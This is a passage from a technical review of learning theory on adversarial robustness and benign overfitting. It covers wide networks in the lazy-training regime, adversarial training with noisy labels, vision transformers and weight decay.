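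Peng and Yang's rates do not apply directly to Hao and Zhang's problems, where the number of features usually grows with n and most directions have almost no variance. Peng and Yang cite a closer result by Xing and colleagues for linear regression with Gaussian inputs and Euclidean attacks. In that setting, ridge regression with a penalty that depends on the attack budget reaches the minimax rate for adversarial risk, so no estimator can improve on its worst-case risk by more than a constant factor. Truncation can still do much better than ridge on a particular problem if the signal lies mainly in high-variance directions, because the minimax guarantee also has to cover problems where it does not.

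## Does the result carry over to neural networks?

The result carries over in part. Hao and Zhang proved that a very wide two-layer network, trained without a penalty until it fits noisy labels, can have vanishing standard risk and diverging adversarial risk. They did not prove that a network's two risks trade off as the penalty changes. Several results on classification describe networks that fit their training data almost perfectly and still withstand adversarial attacks.

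### Networks that behave like linear models

A network's output depends on its parameters w in a complicated way. Close to the starting parameters w₀, however, a first-order expansion is accurate:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)ᵀ(w − w₀).

Here ∇f(w₀, x) lists the derivatives of the output with respect to each parameter. The right side is a linear model that has these derivatives as its features and the parameter changes w − w₀ as its coefficients. It is still nonlinear in the input x.

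The linear approximation works better for wider networks. A wide network can change its output through tiny changes in many neurons, so training hardly moves any single parameter. Researchers call this lazy training, or the neural tangent kernel regime. The kernel K(x, x′) is the inner product of the derivative features at x and x′.

In this regime, gradient descent on the squared error converges to the parameters closest to w₀ that fit every training label. This solution is the ridgeless estimator with derivative features. But the adversary still shifts x rather than the features, so the model's sensitivity is the length of its gradient with respect to x, not the length of w − w₀.

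### Hao and Zhang's Theorem 3

The network has p inputs and m neurons with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero:

f(w, x) = (1/√(mp)) Σⱼ uⱼ max(0, aⱼᵀx).

The weights uⱼ and aⱼ start as independent standard Gaussians, and training changes both layers. The true function is the linearised network at some parameters w* within a fixed distance R of w₀. The labels are this function's values plus noise of constant variance σ². Both risks are defined for the linearised network, so the theorem does not cover any error from the linearisation.

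Let V be the total variance of the inputs, T the total variance of the tail, and 1 the largest variance. The theorem requires that

- m is of larger order than p²,
- p is of larger order than both n and V,
- V is of larger order than n^(3/4),
- k*/n and n Σ_{j>k*} λⱼ²/V² go to 0, and
- nT/V² diverges.

Since T cannot exceed V, the last requirement implies that the total variance V must grow more slowly than n. It must also grow faster than n^(3/4). Neither of the paper's two ridge examples meets both conditions, because their total variances are of order √n and n^(3/4).

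Under these conditions, with high probability and up to constants,

standard risk ≤ R²√(V/p)/n^(1/4) + σ²(n^(−1/8) + k*/n + n Σ_{j>k*} λⱼ²/V²),

adversarial risk ≥ α²σ²nT/V².

The first bound goes to 0 and the second diverges, as in Theorem 1 for linear regression, but both do so slowly. The term n^(−1/8) is still 0.32 at n = 10,000, and the lower bound on adversarial risk grows more slowly than n^(1/4).

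In Hao and Zhang's example, the data have p ≈ n² dimensions, where n is the number of training examples. One direction has variance 1 and the rest have variance about n^(−6/5), so the total variance is about n^(4/5), and the lower bound grows like n^(1/5). With 10,000 training examples, p is about 10⁸, and even a network of width p² would have about 10¹⁶ neurons. Hao and Zhang let the width be eⁿ. The January 2024 version of their paper has no experiments, so it does not test whether networks of ordinary width behave this way.

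### How the proof works

The proof first approximates the kernel matrix K of the training inputs. In high dimensions, different inputs are nearly orthogonal and have nearly the same squared length V. The kernel between two of them is then close to

V/(2πp) + xᵢᵀxⱼ/(2p).

On the diagonal, the kernel is about V/p, but this formula gives only V/(2πp) + V/(2p). Adding the difference gives

K ≈ V/(2πp) · 11ᵀ + XXᵀ/(2p) + (1 − 1/π) · V/(2p) · I,

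where 11ᵀ is the matrix of all ones.

In the second step, Hao and Zhang bound standard risk. The signal part is small because the average of the derivative features' outer products over the training inputs is close to its expected value. For the noise part, they substitute the approximate kernel and apply the bounds from linear regression. The approximation error produces the slow term n^(−1/8).

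The third step bounds sensitivity from below. Up to a constant factor, the noise contributes at least

σ² tr(XXᵀ(XXᵀ + (1 − 1/π)V · I)⁻²)

to the average squared gradient, and this trace is of order nT/V².

Hao and Zhang equate adversarial risk with α² times the average squared gradient. For a nonlinear function this is a first-order approximation, and they don't bound its error. The approximation is reasonable for a fixed budget, because the typical input length √V grows with n, and the function should be nearly linear over distances much shorter than √V.

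### A penalty built into the network

The trace in the third step is the noise part of the squared norm for ridge regression with nλ = (1 − 1/π)V. Although the network has no explicit penalty, the approximate kernel makes its predictions on new inputs close to those of linear ridge regression with an intercept and

λ ≈ 0.68V/n.

The network still fits every training label. If the tail holds nearly all the variance, the linear part of the fit reproduces about 60% of the noise in each label. A nonlinear part, which matters only near the training inputs, reproduces the rest.

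Adding the penalty λ‖w − w₀‖² to the training loss adds nλ to the diagonal of K, which is equivalent to adding 2pλ to the linear penalty. We can therefore use the earlier ridge regression formulas to estimate the penalty's effect on such a network.

### Does the trade-off carry over?

In the setting of Theorem 3, a large penalty gives both low standard risk and bounded sensitivity, because the parameters return to w₀ as the penalty grows. The derivative features have a mean squared length of V/p, so the untrained network's standard risk is at most R²V/p, which goes to 0. Hao and Zhang calculate that the untrained network's average squared gradient is 1/2. In their example, its standard risk is at most of order n^(−6/5), whereas the trained network's is at least of order 1/n according to the approximate formulas. Training on the noisy labels therefore increases both standard and adversarial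 risk.

This happens because the true function is too close to the untrained network. To represent a linear function with a coefficient vector of length 1, the parameters must move a distance of about √(2p), or 14,000 when p = 10⁸, which is impossible with a fixed R.

The trade-off returns when the true function is larger, at least when calculated with the approximate kernel. The next table uses Hao and Zhang's example with n = 10,000, equal tail variances and σ² = 1, but the true function is the strong feature with a coefficient of 1. The last row adds enough penalty to reduce the noise part of the squared norm to 1.

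| Model | Effective penalty κ | Standard risk | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridgeless linear regression | 0.16 | 0.019 | 7.1 |
| Wide network, no penalty | 0.27 | 0.044 | 2.9 |
| Wide network with penalty | 0.40 | 0.081 | 1.5 |

The built-in penalty makes the network both less sensitive and less accurate than ridgeless linear regression. The explicit penalty reduces sensitivity and accuracy further. As n grows, keeping the noise part at 1 multiplies the network's standard risk by a factor of order n^(1/5), so this calculation predicts a trade-off in rate. The calculation is not a proof and applies only to lazy training.

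### Random features and label noise

Earlier work had linked overparameterisation and label noise to adversarial vulnerability. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, studied random features regression, a two-layer network in which the first-layer weights stay at their random starting values and only the output weights are trained. They derived an exact limit for the error under attack as the sample size, the input dimension and the number of parameters grow in proportion.

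They found that a high ratio of parameters to examples can hurt robust generalisation even with adversarial training. This is further evidence that adding parameters does not by itself make a model robust. Hao and Zhang's network differs in that it is far wider relative to the input dimension and is trained without attacks.

In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) identified label noise as one cause of adversarial vulnerability in deep networks, with theoretical and experimental support. They found wrongly labelled images in MNIST and CIFAR, a collection of small photographs. Adversarially trained models misclassified some of these training images, so they did not fit all the noise.

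However, removing the noisy labels was not enough to make deep networks robust, so the guarantee from exact labels in linear regression does not extend to them. Sanyal and colleagues used simple examples to show that the choice of representation can also strongly affect robustness. Hao and Zhang's mechanism can therefore explain at most part of deep networks' vulnerability.

### Fitting flipped labels under attack

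Chen, Cao and Gu's work on adversarially trained linear classifiers was the first theoretical evidence in classification that a model can fit noisy labels without being easy to attack, contrary to what Hao and Zhang's result might suggest. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, question this evidence because Chen and colleagues did not show that their classifier has a small training error under attack. Wang and colleagues then proved a result for two-layer networks that does show this.

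The data form two clusters in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ. Each input is its cluster's centre plus random variation, and each label is wrong with probability at most β, a small constant. Gradient descent trains the first layer on attacked inputs, while the output weights stay fixed. The attack budget α cannot exceed ‖μ‖. The proof requires d to be at least a large constant times both n‖μ‖² and n²(log(n/δ) + α²), where δ is the allowed probability of failure.

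Adversarial training then drives the training loss under attack to 0, so the network fits all the training labels, including the wrong ones, at every allowed shift. On new inputs, the clean error is close to β, the rate of wrong labels. When the attack budget is small enough, the error under attack is also close to β.

Wang and colleagues also train outside the lazy regime, starting from very small weights so that the first gradient step largely determines the network's behaviour. They cite an earlier proof that lazy training conflicts with robustness, so Theorem 3 may describe a regime that is unusually unfavourable to robust networks.

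### Why the classification and regression results are compatible

A simpler classifier illustrates how fitting noise can be harmless at one attack budget and very harmful at another. Let the variation around each centre be Gaussian with variance 1 in every coordinate, and let n = 100, d = 10⁶ and ‖μ‖ = 50. Ten of the training labels are wrong. The classifier's coefficient vector is the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, with no adversarial training.

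This vector is 0.8μ plus random variation of length √(d/n) = 100, and its total length is about 108. A new input from the positive cluster has an average score of 0.8‖μ‖² = 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 108. A shift of length 10 can lower the score by about 1,080, which still leaves nearly every input on the correct side of zero. Yet the classifier also fits the wrong labels in the training data. Each mislabelled training input's own variation contributes about d/n = 10,000 towards the wrong label, which outweighs the 2,000 from the cluster centre.

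With ten times as many dimensions, the random part of the vector grows to about 316. Nearly all clean inputs still get the correct score, because 2,000 is more than six standard deviations above zero. But a shift of length 10 can now lower the score by about 3,190, so it fools the classifier on almost every input.

| Dimensions | Vector length | Shift that reverses a typical score | Result of a shift of length 10 |
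|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 108 | 19 | almost no errors |
| 10⁷ | 319 | 6.3 | almost all inputs misclassified |

In regression, Hao and Zhang fix the attack budget and let the coefficient norm diverge, whereas robust classification requires the budget to stay below the average score divided by the vector's length. Wang and colleagues limit the attack for the same reason.

The error measure also matters, because squared error can rise even when the predicted class stays the same. In the first row, a shift of length 10 moves a typical score more than halfway to zero without changing the class. If the scores were scaled to average ±1, this shift would change a prediction by 0.54 and could add about 0.29 to its squared error.

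Low label noise, Hao and Zhang's suggested explanation for Chen and colleagues' result, accounts for only part of it. Wang and colleagues need the rate of wrong labels to be small, but it can stay above zero as n grows. In the averaging classifier, most of the random part comes from variation in the inputs and would remain if every label were correct. With no wrong labels, the shift needed to reverse a typical score in the first row would rise only from about 19 to 22.

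The training objective also differs, since Theorem 3 uses ordinary squared error and Wang and colleagues train on attacked inputs. But training on attacked inputs does not ensure a good result. In the earlier regression example, adversarial training with a small budget returned the ridgeless estimator. Wang and colleagues also cite experiments by Rice and colleagues on several real datasets, where the test loss under attack began to rise partway through training while the training loss under attack kept falling. So overfitting under attack can be harmful in practice, even though it is benign for some distributions.

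### Vision transformers

Transformers combine different parts of an input through attention, which gives each part a learned weight. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified transformer with one attention layer and a fixed linear output layer. Each image in the paper's data model consists of several patches. One contains a signal vector of length ‖μ‖ that identifies the class, and the others contain Gaussian noise of variance σₚ² orthogonal to the signals.

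The adversary may shift every patch by up to α. If the signal is strong enough for the number of training images and α is at most of order ‖μ‖, adversarial training reaches a training loss near zero under attack. In terms of the signal length, their bounds on the test errors are

clean error ≤ exp(−C‖μ‖²/σₚ²),

error under attack ≤ exp(−C(‖μ‖ − α)²/σₚ²),

where C is a constant. An attack therefore affects the bound as if it shortened the signal by α. If the clean bound is 10⁻⁸, an attack half as long as the signal raises the bound to 10⁻².

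The size of the attack also changes what the model learns. Under small attacks, training proceeds much as it would without them, and the model learns to focus attention on the signal patch. Under moderate attacks, the shifts cancel the updates that would separate signal from noise, so attention stays nearly uniform and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It can still be accurate and robust, but it needs a stronger signal or more training images. Zhang and colleagues report that their experiments on synthetic data and three image datasets agree with the theory.

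They also write that Hao and Zhang's conclusions do not hold for transformers, but their theorem does not test this. Hao and Zhang's result depends on label noise. In this model the labels are always correct, and only the image patches are noisy. A direct test would involve training a transformer on wrong labels and measuring how sensitive it becomes.

### Evidence on weight decay

Weight decay shrinks a network's weights at each training step, and with plain gradient descent it is equivalent to a ridge penalty. The closest test of the ridge trade-off in ordinary networks would therefore be an experiment that varies weight decay and measures both clean and robust accuracy. A brief literature search found no adequate experiment of this kind from 2025 or 2026, although some may exist.

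*Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) addresses part of the question by comparing ordinary weight decay with a version that reduces the effective rank of the weight matrices. The networks train on partly wrong labels, without a clean validation set for choosing when to stop. On MNIST, the spectral version's advantage in accuracy on clean inputs grew with label noise, reaching 17.78 percentage points when 60% of the labels were noisy. For BERT, a language model, the gain was at most 4.59 points. The paper suggests that the spectral version limits the memorisation of wrong labels. If so, it should also reduce sensitivity to attacks under Hao and Zhang's mechanism, but these comparisons measure accuracy only on clean inputs.

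A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions of input space. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) studies how densely these regions are packed near the data, a measure called local complexity. In a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units, trained on part of MNIST, local complexity dropped late in training, and the drop appeared to come earlier with stronger weight decay. In other experiments, including some on CIFAR-10, robustness improved late in training as local complexity fell. These findings suggest that weight decay might improve robustness, but they do not show how much it would reduce clean accuracy.

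A sweep over weight decay could show whether the values that minimize standard and adversarial risk come in the same order as in ridge regression, and how much clean accuracy networks lose when weight decay moves from the first value to the second.
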